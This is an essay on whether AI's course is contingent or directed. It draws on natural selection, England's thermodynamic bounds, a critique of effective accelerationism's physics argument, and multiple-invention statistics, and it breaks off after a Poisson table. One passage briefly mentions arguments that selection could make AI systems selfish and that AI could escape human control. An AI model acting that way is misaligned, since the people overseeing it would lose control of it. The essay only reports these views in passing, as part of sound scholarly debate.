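# Is the path to artificial intelligence contingent or directed? What evolutionary analogies show

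## What gradual, contingent and directed mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) reached its present state through decades of research, investment and accident, and writers disagree about what sort of process that was. Some see a gradual build-up of steps, many of which could have gone differently through chance or choice. Others think that physics, technology's own logic or some form of selection gave the process a direction, so that something like today's systems would have arrived sooner or later, whoever did the work. Both sides draw on evolutionary biology. The novelist Samuel Butler did so as early as 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, in "Darwin Among the Machines", an article predicting that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Evolution does not climb towards ever greater perfection, but many such forecasts assumed that it does and that machines were the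 obvious next step, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine*. Much of the confusion in the present debate comes from words that biologists use more narrowly than other people do.

"Gradual", "contingent" and "directed" concern separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others. "Gradual" concerns whether change comes in small steps or large ones. "Contingent" concerns whether the outcome would have differed if earlier events had. "Directed" concerns what makes a process tend towards a certain kind of outcome, if it does.

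### Natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population caused by some heritable variants leaving more copies than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs. The cubs tend to inherit long legs, and the trait spreads over the generations. Many rounds of selection on many traits can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

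In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced the argument to three conditions: variation (individuals in a population differ), differences in fitness (the variants survive and reproduce at different rates) and heredity (parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations). Genes are not among the conditions, and Lewontin noted that the inheritance could just as well be cultural. He also noted that individuals need not compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in a surplus of broth and one divides faster than the other, selection still occurs. This generality tempts people to apply the theory to machines.

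A test-tube experiment that Lewontin described shows how little natural selection needs. Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it and a single starting molecule. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. Without a substance that hinders copying, the original type and a resistant mutant both doubled in number every minute. With the substance, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. The mutant therefore gains about a quarter of a doubling per minute on the original (1/2.0 − 1/4.1 ≈ 0.26), and if supplies last, a single mutant among some 40,000 ordinary molecules matches their number within about an hour. Nothing in the tube aims at resistance, but anyone who knows the two doubling times can predict that the mutant will overtake the original. They can't predict from those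 times when the copying error that produces the mutant will occur.

Selection has no goal because the variation it works on arises without regard to need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwinism* (2004) describes Darwinian evolution as having two steps. Variants appear for reasons unconnected with what would help the organism, and those that happen to help then persist. The entry also argues, while granting that philosophers dispute the point, that biologists really do explain traits by their purpose, or what they are good for. For example, some male guppies have bright red spots because the spots attract mates and the local predator, a prawn, cannot see red. This explains why the spots spread without requiring that anything foresaw the benefit.

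A process without a goal can still arrive at the same place again and again, and a standard model of selection shows when it will. Take a gene with two versions, A and a, at frequencies p and q, where q = 1 − p. Let w_D be the fitness of organisms with two copies of A, w_H that of organisms with one of each, and w_R that of organisms with two copies of a. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

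p′ = (w_D p² + w_H pq) / (w_D p² + 2 w_H pq + w_R q²).

If a gene has two variants, A and a, and individuals with one of each have fitness 1 while those with two copies of the same variant have fitness 0.8, the population settles at half A and half a, whether it began at 10 per cent A or at 90. If the two fitness values are swapped, a population that begins at 60 per cent A ends up entirely A, and one that begins at 40 per cent loses A altogether. Selection is blind in both cases, but the starting point affects where the population ends up only in the second. So even if AI does evolve by natural selection, that alone would not establish whether its course was contingent.

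The half-and-half population also shows why Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. The pure types still do worse, so selection continues, but the population no longer changes. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has used cases like this to argue that a population can meet the conditions and still not evolve.

### Pace

Gradual change happens in small steps, though people often use the term to mean slow change. Darwin believed that evolution was both slow and gradual, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Darwinism points out that change can be one without the other. A population that reaches a place full of unoccupied niches may fill them rapidly but still in small steps, a process biologists call adaptive radiation. Change can also be slow but happen in jumps. Punctuated equilibrium, the hypothesis that short bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability, may be an example.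 In this sense of gradual, a technology could become unrecognisable in three years and still have developed gradually.

Some biological change is abrupt. When two plant species cross and the hybrid's chromosome set doubles, a new species can form almost at once. *On the road to diploidization* describes this route as potentially instantaneous. The goatsbeards, a group of daisy-like plants, suggest that such sudden change can also be repeatable. Three European species reached the Pacific Northwest of North America in the early 1900s, and crosses between them have since produced two new species there. One formed at least 21 separate times and the other at least 11, according to *Transcriptome Dynamics of the Inflorescence in Reciprocally Formed Allopolyploid Tragopogon miscellus*. *Trajectories of Homoeolog-Specific Expression in Allotetraploid Tragopogon castellanus Populations* reports that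 neither formed in Europe, where the parent species live apart. The abrupt change was highly repeatable, but only after a historical accident had brought the parent species together.

### Two senses of contingency

It is unclear whether to call the goatsbeards' outcome "contingent", because it depended on a shipment of plants but then happened repeatedly. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two meanings of the word.

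Beatty called one sense of contingency unpredictability: from the same starting point, evolution can lead to different outcomes. Chance in which individuals reproduce is enough to cause this. In a simulation that Beatty reproduced, populations of 100 individuals started with identical gene frequencies and diverged over 100 generations without any selection. The chance order in which mutations arise can also cause divergence, even under identical selection. For example, two identical populations in identical surroundings might differ only in whether a useful mutation appears first in gene X or gene Y. Whether the next mutation helps may depend on which of these is already present, so the populations can diverge permanently.

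The other idea is causal dependence, which means that where a lineage ends up depends on where it began. Beatty contrasted this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position doesn't show which route it took. Whales have no more use for legs than fish have, but they still have a rudimentary pelvis because they descend from four-legged animals and selection has not completely erased it.

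The two senses fit together, and an outcome is contingent in the full sense if the earlier states were necessary for it but not sufficient. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who made the question famous by asking what would happen if one replayed the tape of life, tended to shift between the two senses. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty insisted that a proper replay starts from an identical point and lets chance produce the first small difference. An experimenter who alters the starting point by hand learns how sensitive the outcome is to the change, but not whether chance would have produced that change.

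In this debate, the opposite of contingency is convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar results. The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean are a good example, and they changed gradually. Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has a short-legged lizard with well-developed toe pads that lives on twigs, a longer-legged one that lives on trunks and the ground, and two other types that live on other parts of the tree. Biologists have tested how well the lizards' bodies suit their perches by chasing them along rods of different widths and timing them. Because the island lineages are closely related and live in similar surroundings, they show that evolution can repeat itself from similar beginnings, but not that it would do so from any beginning.

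For AI, the two senses of contingency call for different evidence. Someone who says that AI research rerun from 1950 would have ended elsewhere is claiming unpredictability. The claim that today's systems were shaped by chips engineers first designed for video games is about causal dependence, and it could be true even if every rerun came out the same.

### Where a direction comes from

A process can get its direction from several sources. For the marble, the source is physics. Incentives provide a direction when many people stand to gain from the same invention. In the RNA experiment, the direction came from blind selection, in which no agent chooses which variants multiply. In dog breeding, it comes from the foresight of a breeder who decides which dogs may mate. Nineteenth-century biologists also proposed an inner drive, but that explanation failed.

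This idea is called orthogenesis, or "straight-line" evolution. The botanist Carl Nägeli gave it its most ambitious form, a belief in progress, when he proposed in 1884 that organisms contain an inner perfecting principle. The zoologist Theodor Eimer, who popularised the term in 1898, made a more modest claim. In passages reprinted in UCLouvain's *Orthogenesis and "Runaway Evolution"*, he maintained that organisms develop in definite directions through physiological causes, "without the least regard for utility". Darwin's theory requires a wide assortment of variations for selection to work on, and Eimer denied that this assortment exists. If organisms vary in only a few directions, selection can do little more than remove the failures.

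The main example of orthogenesis was the so-called Irish elk, an extinct giant deer whose antlers weighed up to 40 kilograms and spanned as much as three and a half metres. Such antlers seemed useless in a fight and dangerous to their owner. Supporters of orthogenesis argued that the species could vary only towards larger antlers, so its antlers kept getting larger until it died out. This explanation was attractive when nobody knew how heredity worked, but biologists abandoned it after early geneticists found little evidence that variation is restricted in this way. Biologists now accept the much weaker claim that some mutations are more likely than others and can bias evolution locally. Gould later measured 79 skulls and antlers and found that larger deer had disproportionately large antlers, so selection for body size could have enlarged the antlers too. But he thought the antlers were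 useful in themselves, for display to rivals and mates, and attributed the extinction to a change of climate.

The trend in the fossils was real, but Eimer was wrong to infer its cause from its shape. Anyone looking at a steadily rising curve of AI capability could make the same mistake, since physical law, commercial pressure, selection or deliberate planning could each produce such a curve.

### How AI is made, and where the analogy applies

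Today's AI is produced by a mixture of design and automatic adjustment. A laboratory chooses the data, the hardware, the layout of a neural network and an objective, which is a numerical measure of error. The network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random and are never set individually by hand. In the first stage of training a language model, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The error is large if the actual next word got a low probability. The training program then calculates the gradient, or slope, for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error (new weight = old weight − step size × slope), and the program repeats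 this over an enormous number of examples. Later stages usually score whole answers or completed tasks instead.

An evolutionary analogy for AI can apply to weights during training, models in a market, or technologies over history. It fits weights least well. Ordinary training adjusts a single network, so there is no population and nothing reproduces, and each adjustment responds to the measured error, whereas mutations arise regardless of need. The analogy fits models in a market better, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of those that succeed. This arguably meets Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich object that developers also borrow freely from rival lineages and make large design changes all at once, with some idea of what the changes will do, so the process is Darwinian only to a degree. For whole technologies, such as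 the neural network or the digital computer, the units are hard to count, and there is only one history to examine.

An argument that holds at one of these levels may fail at another, as also happens in biology. Lewontin noted that in the fungus *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of its normal counterpart, but a fungus with only the mutant kind dies. Selection therefore favours the mutant among particles but works against it among fungi. Similarly, a trait that training suppresses in a model could spread through the market if customers preferred models that have it.

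Five views of AI's course differ mainly on whether it has a direction and, if so, where that direction comes from. On the thermodynamic view, it comes from the flow of energy through matter, and intelligence is a late product of that flow. Technological determinists think physical constraints and incentives largely determine which technologies appear and in what order. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems are coming under natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply that people select AI much as breeders select animals, and that the danger is that AI will escape their control. Contingency theorists doubt that anything fixed the course in advance. They think early choices, some of them accidental, became hard to reverse, and that other choices could have led to a different kind of AI.

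## The view that thermodynamics drives the world towards intelligence

The strongest claim that AI's course has a direction comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc. This movement formed online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known writer is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who at first published under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon argues from the physics of heat that matter itself tends towards intelligence, whereas people who want faster technology usually point to the diseases it could cure or the wealth it could create.

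### The argument and its ancestor

His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a list of loosely connected points that can be arranged into an argument. Free energy here means energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or fuel, and dissipation means the release of absorbed energy as heat.

1. Matter with a supply of free energy rearranges itself so as to capture more of that energy and dissipate it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
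2. Life is a case of it. Living things capture free energy, and more copies capture more of it, so evolution by natural selection is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence continues the process on a shorter timescale, because it finds patterns that lead to resources.
4. States, companies and markets are larger organisms made of many agents, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to whatever captures energy best. Artificial minds come next.
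5. Physics therefore favours the growth of intelligence.
6. People ought to help this growth along and not try to slow it.

In "Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution" (1922), the mathematician and chemist Alfred Lotka argued that an organism able to tap energy that others leave unused gains an advantage. Natural selection should then increase the total flow of energy through the living world as long as an unused surplus remains. Where the supply is limited, Lotka added, the advantage goes to organisms that use their energy economically. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed Lotka's argument into what is now called the maximum power principle.

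Lotka derived his direction from natural selection, so it applies only where something reproduces with heritable variation. Verdon instead derives natural selection from thermodynamics. If this derivation worked, the direction would apply to all matter with a supply of free energy, including markets and machines that don't reproduce in any ordinary sense. Whether it works depends largely on what England showed.

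### Why the second law permits order

Entropy is, roughly, the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what an observer sees. A shuffled deck has higher entropy than a sorted one because far more orderings count as shuffled. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall (apart from fluctuations too small to matter here). Part of the system can still become more orderly if the rest becomes disordered by at least as much, as when a freezer turns water into ice and warms the kitchen.

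*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* gives the minimum heat released by writing a text. Turning a random string of L letters, from an alphabet of n, into one particular string releases at least kT × L × ln n of heat. Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, so kT is roughly the energy of one random thermal jolt. For DNA, which has four letters, the minimum is about 1.4 kT per letter.

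The second law of thermodynamics permits a lot of order on Earth because the planet absorbs high-energy photons from the sun and emits low-energy infrared ones. In *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, the neuroscientist Ueltzhöffer (2020) estimates that this raises the entropy of the light about twentyfold. But bare rock also converts sunlight to infrared, so the second law explains why life is possible on a sunlit planet without explaining why it would arise there.

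### England's bound on self-replication

England tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the physics. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), he derived the minimum heat that anything must release when it copies itself, given how fast it grows and how long its copies last.

The derivation starts with single arrangements of atoms. At equilibrium, jumps from an arrangement i to an arrangement j are exactly as frequent as jumps from j to i. Low-energy arrangements are more common at equilibrium, by a factor that grows exponentially with the energy gap. For the traffic to balance, each downhill jump must therefore be more probable than the matching uphill jump by that same factor. The lost energy leaves as heat, Q, which gives

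P(i → j) / P(j → i) = e^(Q/kT).

A change that releases 5 kT of heat is therefore about 150 times as likely as its exact reverse. The rule is about the probabilities of jumps between states, so it also holds for systems far from equilibrium.

Biologists don't see arrangements of atoms; they see one bacterium or two. So England grouped the arrangements. Call a flask with one replicator and its ingredients state I, and a flask with two replicators state II. Many paths lead from I to II, and they release different amounts of heat. The entropy inside the flask also changes, by ΔS. Write s for the total entropy that one path produces, inside and outside the flask, in units of k. Averaging over all the paths gives an exact result:

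average of e^(−s) = P(II → I) / P(I → II).

The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms therefore turns the equation into an inequality, in which Q is now the average heat:

Q/kT + ΔS/k ≥ ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)].

In a short time dt, a replicator copies itself with probability g dt, where g is its growth rate. The new copy falls back into the ingredients it came from with probability d dt, where d is the decay rate. The dt cancels, and what remains is England's bound:

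Q/kT + ΔS/k ≥ ln(g/d).

Fast growth and durable copies both make replication harder to reverse, and a less reversible process must produce more entropy. If building a copy lowers the entropy inside the flask, the process must release enough heat to compensate. The minimum heat rises logarithmically with the growth rate, so doubling the rate adds only 0.7 kT.

England's first example was a self-replicating RNA molecule that other researchers had evolved in the laboratory. It doubled in an hour, while the relevant bond in RNA has a half-life of about four years in water. The ratio of the growth rate to the decay rate, g/d, is therefore about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is 10.5. At room temperature, this gives a minimum heat of slightly more than 6 kilocalories per mole, though England put it at 7. Measurements suggest that the reaction releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, with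 a half-life he took to be 30 million years. A DNA molecule doubling every hour by the same reaction would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction releases. England found this intriguing because many biologists already suspected, for other reasons, that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

He concluded that the RNA molecule works close to its thermodynamic limit. That is fair for heat but misleading for speed. Because the bound is logarithmic, 10 kilocalories would allow the RNA to double in well under a minute. The bound rules out the DNA version at that pace but does little to explain why the RNA takes an hour.

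For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, England estimated that a dividing cell releases less than six times the minimum heat. (An earlier draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), put the figure at less than three because it used a different model of how a cell might fall apart.) MIT News concluded that bacteria could grow dramatically faster without breaking the second law. England explained why they don't: a replicator consists of particular materials "with a contingent set of properties", and its slowest reactions probably limit it far more tightly than thermodynamics does. This explanation is hard to reconcile with using his paper to argue that history has a direction.

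The bound also doesn't always favour sophistication. A replicator can lower the heat it must release by being simpler or by wearing out sooner, and England described both as possible strategies for success. Nor is the bound enough to support Verdon's second premise, that thermodynamics favours whatever replicates better. It sets only the minimum heat that growth must release, so a replicator that releases more heat may grow faster, but it need not.

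In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) disputes the bound itself, accepting the general inequality but denying that growth and decay rates can be put into it. Suppose that a molecule X copies itself by using up an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X. The exact reverse needs two copies of X to meet, and such meetings increase with the square of the population. Decay by this route therefore has no fixed rate per copy, so there is no decay rate d to put into the inequality. Suppose instead that a lone X can turn straight back into A. Then A must also turn into X unaided, at least as fast as copying produces it, so X isn't really replicating.

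Real replicators mostly decay into waste products rather than their original ingredients. England measured this kind of decay, in which water breaks RNA apart. He assumed that true reversal is slower still, but Kolchinsky points out that with enough of a by-product called pyrophosphate in the solution, reversal can take about a minute per RNA letter, compared with four years for breakage by water. When replicators decay into waste, growth and decay are separate processes with no universal law connecting them. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation, and putting that rate into the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 kT per division. By England's own estimate, an actual division produces tens of billions of times as much entropy, so the minimum is too low to constrain anything.

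### Dissipative adaptation

The bound concerns things that already replicate, whereas Verdon's first premise is about matter in general and rests on a later hypothesis, which England set out in "Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly" (2015). Driven matter is matter that an outside source, such as sunlight, shaking or an oscillating field, keeps doing work on. As *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) summarises the hypothesis, the states that a driven system is most likely to reach and stay in tend to be those with a history of absorbing exceptional amounts of work and then releasing it as heat. The released heat makes the last step hard to undo, so the system enters such states more easily than it leaves them.

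The mathematics comes from the same rule about forward and reverse probabilities. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compared two possible futures, A and B, of one driven system. With some simplifying assumptions, they obtained

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(A)/R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. R is the probability of the reverse journey, which stands in for how easy the outcome is to reach, because a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from path to path.

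If A and B match in everything except heat, and A releases 3 kT more, A is about 20 times as likely. This is what it means to say that physics "exponentially" favours dissipation. But if A also has a higher barrier, enough to lower its R term by 5, B becomes about seven times as likely as A. The argument therefore depends heavily on all else being equal, and the terms may not vary separately. By the rule we started from, a journey that releases more heat is harder to reverse, so a larger Ψ often comes with a smaller R.

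Perunov and colleagues acknowledged two difficulties with using the formula. First, it requires the reverse probabilities, and anyone who knows those might as well simulate the whole system. Second, rare paths can dominate the average. Suppose that 999 paths in 1,000 release 20 kT of heat and the last releases none. The average of e^(−Q/kT) is then about 0.001, nearly all of it from the one path that releases no heat, so the system counts as though it released about 7 kT instead of 20 kT. Perunov and colleagues reduced the second problem by averaging only over the likely paths, but the reverse probabilities remain unknown.

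Two simulations from 2017 give the hypothesis some support. Horowitz and England simulated a mixture of many chemicals with randomly chosen reactions, in surroundings that could drive the reactions strongly only at rare combinations of concentrations. Over long times the mixtures were biased towards those finely tuned, strongly driven states, although other runs settled close to equilibrium. Kachman, Owen and England simulated particles that could bind and separate while a periodic force pushed them. The particles tended to form structures that resonated at the frequency of the force, and the extra work these structures absorbed helped to stabilise them. Ueltzhöffer cites both as corroboration, and they show that driven matter can come to fit its surroundings without natural selection. But they are toy models in which the researchers chose the drive, the particles and the possible reactions,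 nothing copied itself, and the structures that formed were far from being able to plan.

The hypothesis is also easy to misread, because it concerns how much heat a system released on the way to a state, rather than how much it releases once there. A wine glass that shatters at a singer's note has absorbed a lot of energy, but the shards barely respond to the note. An atom can likewise adapt to light by reaching a state in which it dissipates none. If the atom has two low-energy states and one excited state, and the light affects only one of the low states, the atom absorbs and re-emits light until it happens to drop into the other low state, where it stops absorbing. England later worked with Chvykov and colleagues on a different principle, which they called low rattling (2021). In that work, a group of small robots with flapping arms spent most of its time in the arrangements where the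 flapping jostled it least.

Some driven systems settle into states that absorb more and more energy, while others settle into states that keep the energy out. Verdon's first premise covers only the first kind.

### From a tendency to a forecast

The premise might still hold for the Earth, even if it fails for matter in general, because the Earth meets the theory's conditions. The sun does work on it, and cold space takes its heat. The universe as a whole does not meet them, since as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique by a writer who accepts England's derivation, makes this point against talk of a "will of the universe" and then applies the theory to actual cases.

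Sunlight that falls on a tree's leaves ends up as heat, and so does sunlight that falls on bare ground, so the dissipation is nearly the same with or without the tree. Mercury has no life, but it also turns sunlight into heat, and it receives roughly the same total amount as the Earth because it is much smaller but much closer to the sun. Life sometimes darkens a planet and so captures light that would have been reflected, but dark volcanic rock absorbs light about as well as a forest.

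Whether a planet develops life, or a civilisation, depends on its chemistry, its temperature and the steps that lead from one structure to the next. The formula includes these in Ω and R, which nobody can calculate for a planet. The critique concludes that one would have to study the details anyway and that the equation offers very little help. This seems right, and it applies even more to technology. A physicist can predict that a gas will fill a room because the individual accidents of an enormous number of molecules average out. But the history of computing happened only once, and some of its accidents may have mattered a great deal.

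Ueltzhöffer gives the premise about intelligence a better defence than Verdon did. He asks what separates intelligent systems from stars, flames and lightning, which also dissipate energy. The sun alone dissipates vastly more than the whole biosphere. He starts from a result by Still and colleagues. Any physical system that responds to its surroundings carries some information about them in its state, and part of this information helps to predict what the surroundings will do next. The amount that doesn't help sets a minimum on the work that the system wastes, so a system that must waste little energy has to hold mostly predictive information.

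On Ueltzhöffer's account, dissipating structures build up in layers. Plants live on sunlight, animals live on plants, and each layer has a smaller energy difference to live on than the one below it. A structure in the higher layers therefore survives only if it is very efficient, and efficiency requires prediction. Total dissipation is still higher with such a structure than without it, so organisms' efficient use of energy only appears to contradict a law that favours entropy.

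The argument is clever, and it supplies the link between heat and intelligence that the *Notes* lack. But it holds only if the energy is hard to reach and varies in ways worth predicting, the available structures are varied enough, and the margin for survival is thin. Ueltzhöffer proposed these as conditions for future simulations and did not report a test of them. Prediction in his sense can also be very simple, since a bacterium that swims towards sugar does some of it.

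The premise about markets relies on biology as well as physics. According to the *Notes*, the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem makes the growth of average fitness proportional to the variance in fitness, so a society that permits more variety adapts faster and regulation slows it down. The actual theorem is narrower. It covers only the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, and relates it to the part of the variance that offspring reliably inherit. In the earlier example of a gene with two variants, individuals with one of each have fitness 1 and the others have 0.8. When the two variants are equally common, fitness still varies between individuals, but average fitness stays at 0.9 indefinitely. Variety may well be good for an economy, but economists would have to test that claim, because Fisher's theorem doesn't prove it.

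### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all of this were wrong and physics did favour the growth of intelligence, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morals tend to slide from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. Every statement in England's papers is about probabilities. Getting from there to "accelerate" requires the further premise that people should promote whatever is probable, which hardly anyone believes. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

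*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates a further problem with the example of someone falling out of an aeroplane, who doesn't get to decide whether to obey gravity. If physics fixes the outcome, no movement is needed to support it. If people can speed it up or slow it down, the physical preference is weak enough to resist, and they need some other reason to want the outcome.

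Defenders have two replies, both in the *Notes*. One is that the advice is conditional. Part of the text is addressed to anyone who "seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", and for such a person the "ought" follows from a goal they already have. This reply is valid, but it gives up the claim to derive the goal from physics. Someone who cares about human welfare, or about which intelligence grows, can ignore the advice.

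The other, prudential reply is that societies that adopt better forms of intelligence will gain resources, and those that hold back will lose ground to them. This may be true, and it is a serious difficulty for calls to slow AI. But it is an argument from competition and doesn't depend on England's work. It also doesn't show that the winners will be good. The *Notes* claim, as reassurance, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage to conscious ones, but England's formula has terms only for heat, fluctuations and ease of access, not for consciousness.

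The wording of the *Notes* also shifts, from matter capturing free energy to "convert it to more entropy" near the beginning to civilisations "converting it to utility" in the passage on the will of the universe. Entropy and utility are very different goals. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calculates that if entropy were the goal, the best strategy would be to throw everything into a black hole, which yields more entropy than any number of generations of bacteria could make from the same matter. The entropy of all the stars is some 44 orders of magnitude below that of the horizon at the edge of the observable universe, so nothing humans or machines ever do will noticeably change the total.

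### What would count against it, and what it predicts for AI

A view about the direction of history should rule out some possible observations. Data centres look like a good place to test the thermodynamic view, since they are where AI turns electricity into heat. Their total electricity use is rising, and the International Energy Agency put it at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. Meanwhile, the energy needed for each computation has been falling for decades.

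If the theory is that the world moves towards more total dissipation, the rising total fits it and the falling energy per computation is irrelevant. If the theory is that the world moves towards structures that each dissipate more, the falling figure counts against it. Defenders can reply, following Lotka, that efficiency and growth go together, since an efficient user can do more with the same energy. Ueltzhöffer's layers allow a similar reply. But after these replies, both a rise and a fall in energy per computation would fit the view.

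Total dissipation is the fairer test, then, and the record is mixed. Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that computing in data centres had grown more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use had risen by only about 6 per cent, so the additional computing produced hardly any extra heat. Demand then grew faster than efficiency, and electricity use climbed. Economics easily explains both periods. Operators pay for electricity, so they cut waste, but they buy more of it when customers want more computing than the efficiency gains can cover. The thermodynamic view would have to explain why a tendency towards greater dissipation had so little effect between 2010 and 2018.

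A better test is to look for cases where profit and dissipation point in different directions. A 100-megawatt data centre and a 100-megawatt bank of electric heaters release the same heat, yet investors pay enormous sums for the data centre and would not build the heaters in a desert. They want the computation, and they pay engineers to reduce the heat. Evidence that technologies spread in proportion to the energy they dissipate, even where dissipation earns nothing, would support the thermodynamic view. Long growth in AI's abilities on a flat energy supply, while more energy was available and cheap, would count against it. The *Notes* specify no such result in advance, so the view in its present form is closer to an outlook than to a theory.

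The view still implies some predictions about AI. Civilisation should capture more and more energy, with AI taking a growing share. Intelligence should move from brains to machines and eventually leave the Earth, because most free energy lies elsewhere. Attempts to plan or restrain the process centrally should fail, or those who try should fall behind. Some of this may come true, but most of it also follows from the simpler assumption that people will pay for useful machines, which is where technological determinism starts. The physics doesn't give dates for these predictions or favour neural networks over other designs. It also doesn't determine whether the resulting systems would share human aims, since a machine indifferent to people could dissipate energy just as well as one that looked after them.

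## The view that technology follows a fixed path

Technological determinists think that AI would have been developed even if none of the people who built it had been born, because if people will pay for useful machines, someone will eventually build them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a particularly bold version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people build dams. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now.

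The view that technology follows a fixed path combines several claims. The set of technologies could be fixed, so that telephones arrive in every history that lasts long enough. The order could be fixed, so that the telegraph always comes before the telephone. The date could also be fixed, at least to within a decade or two, and so could the form, including details such as the handset and the dial. Someone can believe that telephones were inevitable without believing that they had to arrive in 1876, and evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

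### Multiple discovery

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone at the same patent office. Ten years later, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by running a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Barnett and colleagues conclude from such cases that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist, and they think AI fits this pattern. From the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

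In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed. Robert Merton later collected 261 cases of his own and gave the standard interpretation. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators attend to the problem. He thought that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining. Many of them would have been made again if the first discoverer had not published, because researchers tend to drop a project when someone beats them to it.

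Surveys suggest that scientists often anticipate one another's work. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists. Of these, 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said three times or more.

But Clancy objects, in *How common is independent discovery?*, that a list of repeated independent discoveries shows only that they are possible. To learn how common they are, researchers have to start from a list of inventions and then look for rival inventors. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, did this for about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some kind of multiple effort behind 105 of them, and in 72 cases at least two people succeeded or nearly did. Clancy's tentative estimates are far lower, at 2 to 3 per cent for simultaneous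 scientific discoveries and perhaps an 8 per cent chance that someone reinvents a given invention within a decade. Potter suspects that his rate is higher because important problems attract more inventors. If so, the chance of multiple invention should be towards the high end for AI, since a great many people have wanted it.

### What the Poisson model implies

Most lists of multiples omit discoveries with one maker, and no list can include discoveries that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton found a way to reason about both. He pooled Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue with similar ones, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many discoveries had two makers, how many had three, and so on. By Kelly's account, the counts followed a Poisson distribution, which arises when a great many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If people make a given discovery μ times on average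 in some period, the probability that exactly k of them make it is

P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

Under this formula, discoveries with three makers are μ/3 times as common as discoveries with two. One can therefore estimate μ by counting both kinds, then use μ to estimate how many discoveries had one maker or none.

Suppose that μ is 1. The chance that nobody makes a given discovery in the period is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also 37 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for two or more. So people make 63 per cent of the possible discoveries, and two or more people make 42 per cent of those (26/63). Discovery is not inevitable in this case, though a historian who saw so many multiples might well call it so. The other 58 per cent of the discoveries made each depended on one person, and more than a third of the possible discoveries went unmade.

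| Average number of makers (μ) | Share of actual discoveries with two or more makers | Share of possible discoveries that nobody makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |

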